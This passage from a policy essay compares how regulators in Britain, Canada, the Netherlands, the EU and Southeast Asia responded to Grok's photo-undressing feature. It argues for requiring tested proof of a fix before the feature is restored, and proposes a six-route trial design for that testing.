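An authority can accept an undertaking, which is a formal promise from the company, and monitor whether the company keeps it. Alternatively, it can keep the feature switched off until the company has shown that the fix works. Authorities used versions of both approaches in the Grok cases, but their powers differed greatly.

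| Authority | Routes | Evidence used | Who had to show what | Outcome by early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines | Not specified | Company commitments; no published tests | No published requirement for proof | Access restored |
| Ofcom | X; only age checks on standalone Grok | Binding information requests | Ofcom has to establish a breach | Case open |
| Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada | Chatbot in X, reply account, standalone service | Companies' answers and public sources | Companies asked to prove the safeguards worked | Unresolved; feature still running in June |
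| Amsterdam District Court | Grok generally, and its integration with X | Offlimits' test and the companies' statements | Offlimits had to raise doubt; companies had to answer it | Interim ban with daily penalties |
| European Commission | Grok within X, under the Digital Services Act | Investigation continuing | Commission has to establish a breach | No final decision apparent |

The best argument for accepting an undertaking is speed. A company can promise regular data within days, and people can keep using the product for harmless purposes in the meantime. An undertaking can also give an authority information it has no power to demand, such as the audits Canada obtained. Requiring proof first can become an indefinite ban if the authority never defines what proof would be enough. Governments could also misuse a power to keep a service offline for political reasons. Ofcom has said that blocking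 a website in Britain requires a court order, which must meet a high legal bar, partly because of the effect on freedom of expression.

But an undertaking leaves the people in the photographs exposed while the authority waits for data. If demand stayed at its January level and the block failed 1% of the time, Grok would make about 240,000 sexualized images between one quarterly report and the next. Demand has almost certainly fallen since then, but the first report still arrives too late for anyone whose picture Grok has already altered. Unless the authority specifies in advance what to count, the company also makes that choice, which leads to evidence like X's claim to have halved an unspecified total.

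Requiring a company to prove that a fix works before it reopens a service gives it a reason to hurry. If xAI had needed figures to reopen its standalone service, it would have had a strong incentive to develop a reliable way of counting harmful edits. Instead, it could refuse Canada's recommendation and keep operating, so lacking the figures did it little harm.

The Amsterdam order falls between the two approaches. xAI faced a penalty if its assurances were wrong, but it did not have to prove its fix to an independent tester before continuing. This works best when somebody regularly tests the product and the penalty is large enough to deter the company. A €10 million limit, reached after 100 days, may not deter a company of SpaceX's size very much.

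For an undressing feature, I think it's better to require proof that the fix works before the feature returns, as long as the authority suspends as little as possible. The harm can't be undone, and xAI could stop Grok from editing photographs of people while still letting users edit pictures of objects and landscapes. Canada asked for a suspension of the whole image generator, which made it easier for the companies to call the request excessive. The governments in Southeast Asia blocked the chatbot itself, so people also couldn't ask it ordinary questions while testing continued.

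The authority should then set a test that the company can pass. The Grok tab, the standalone app and Grok.com would each be tested with a free and a paid account, making six combinations. To show that every combination had a failure rate below 5%, an independent tester would need to run 59 trials on each without a failure. That is 354 trials in total, which could be finished within days. The tester would have to use requests that were new to the company and be legally able to handle the images.

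A 5% limit is too high for a service with this many users, so the company would also have to open its logs to show that the rate is much lower. The authority could restore each route once it passed, starting with a small share of accounts, and then rely on monitoring. If monitoring found a serious failure, the company would have to suspend that route again without waiting for a new investigation.
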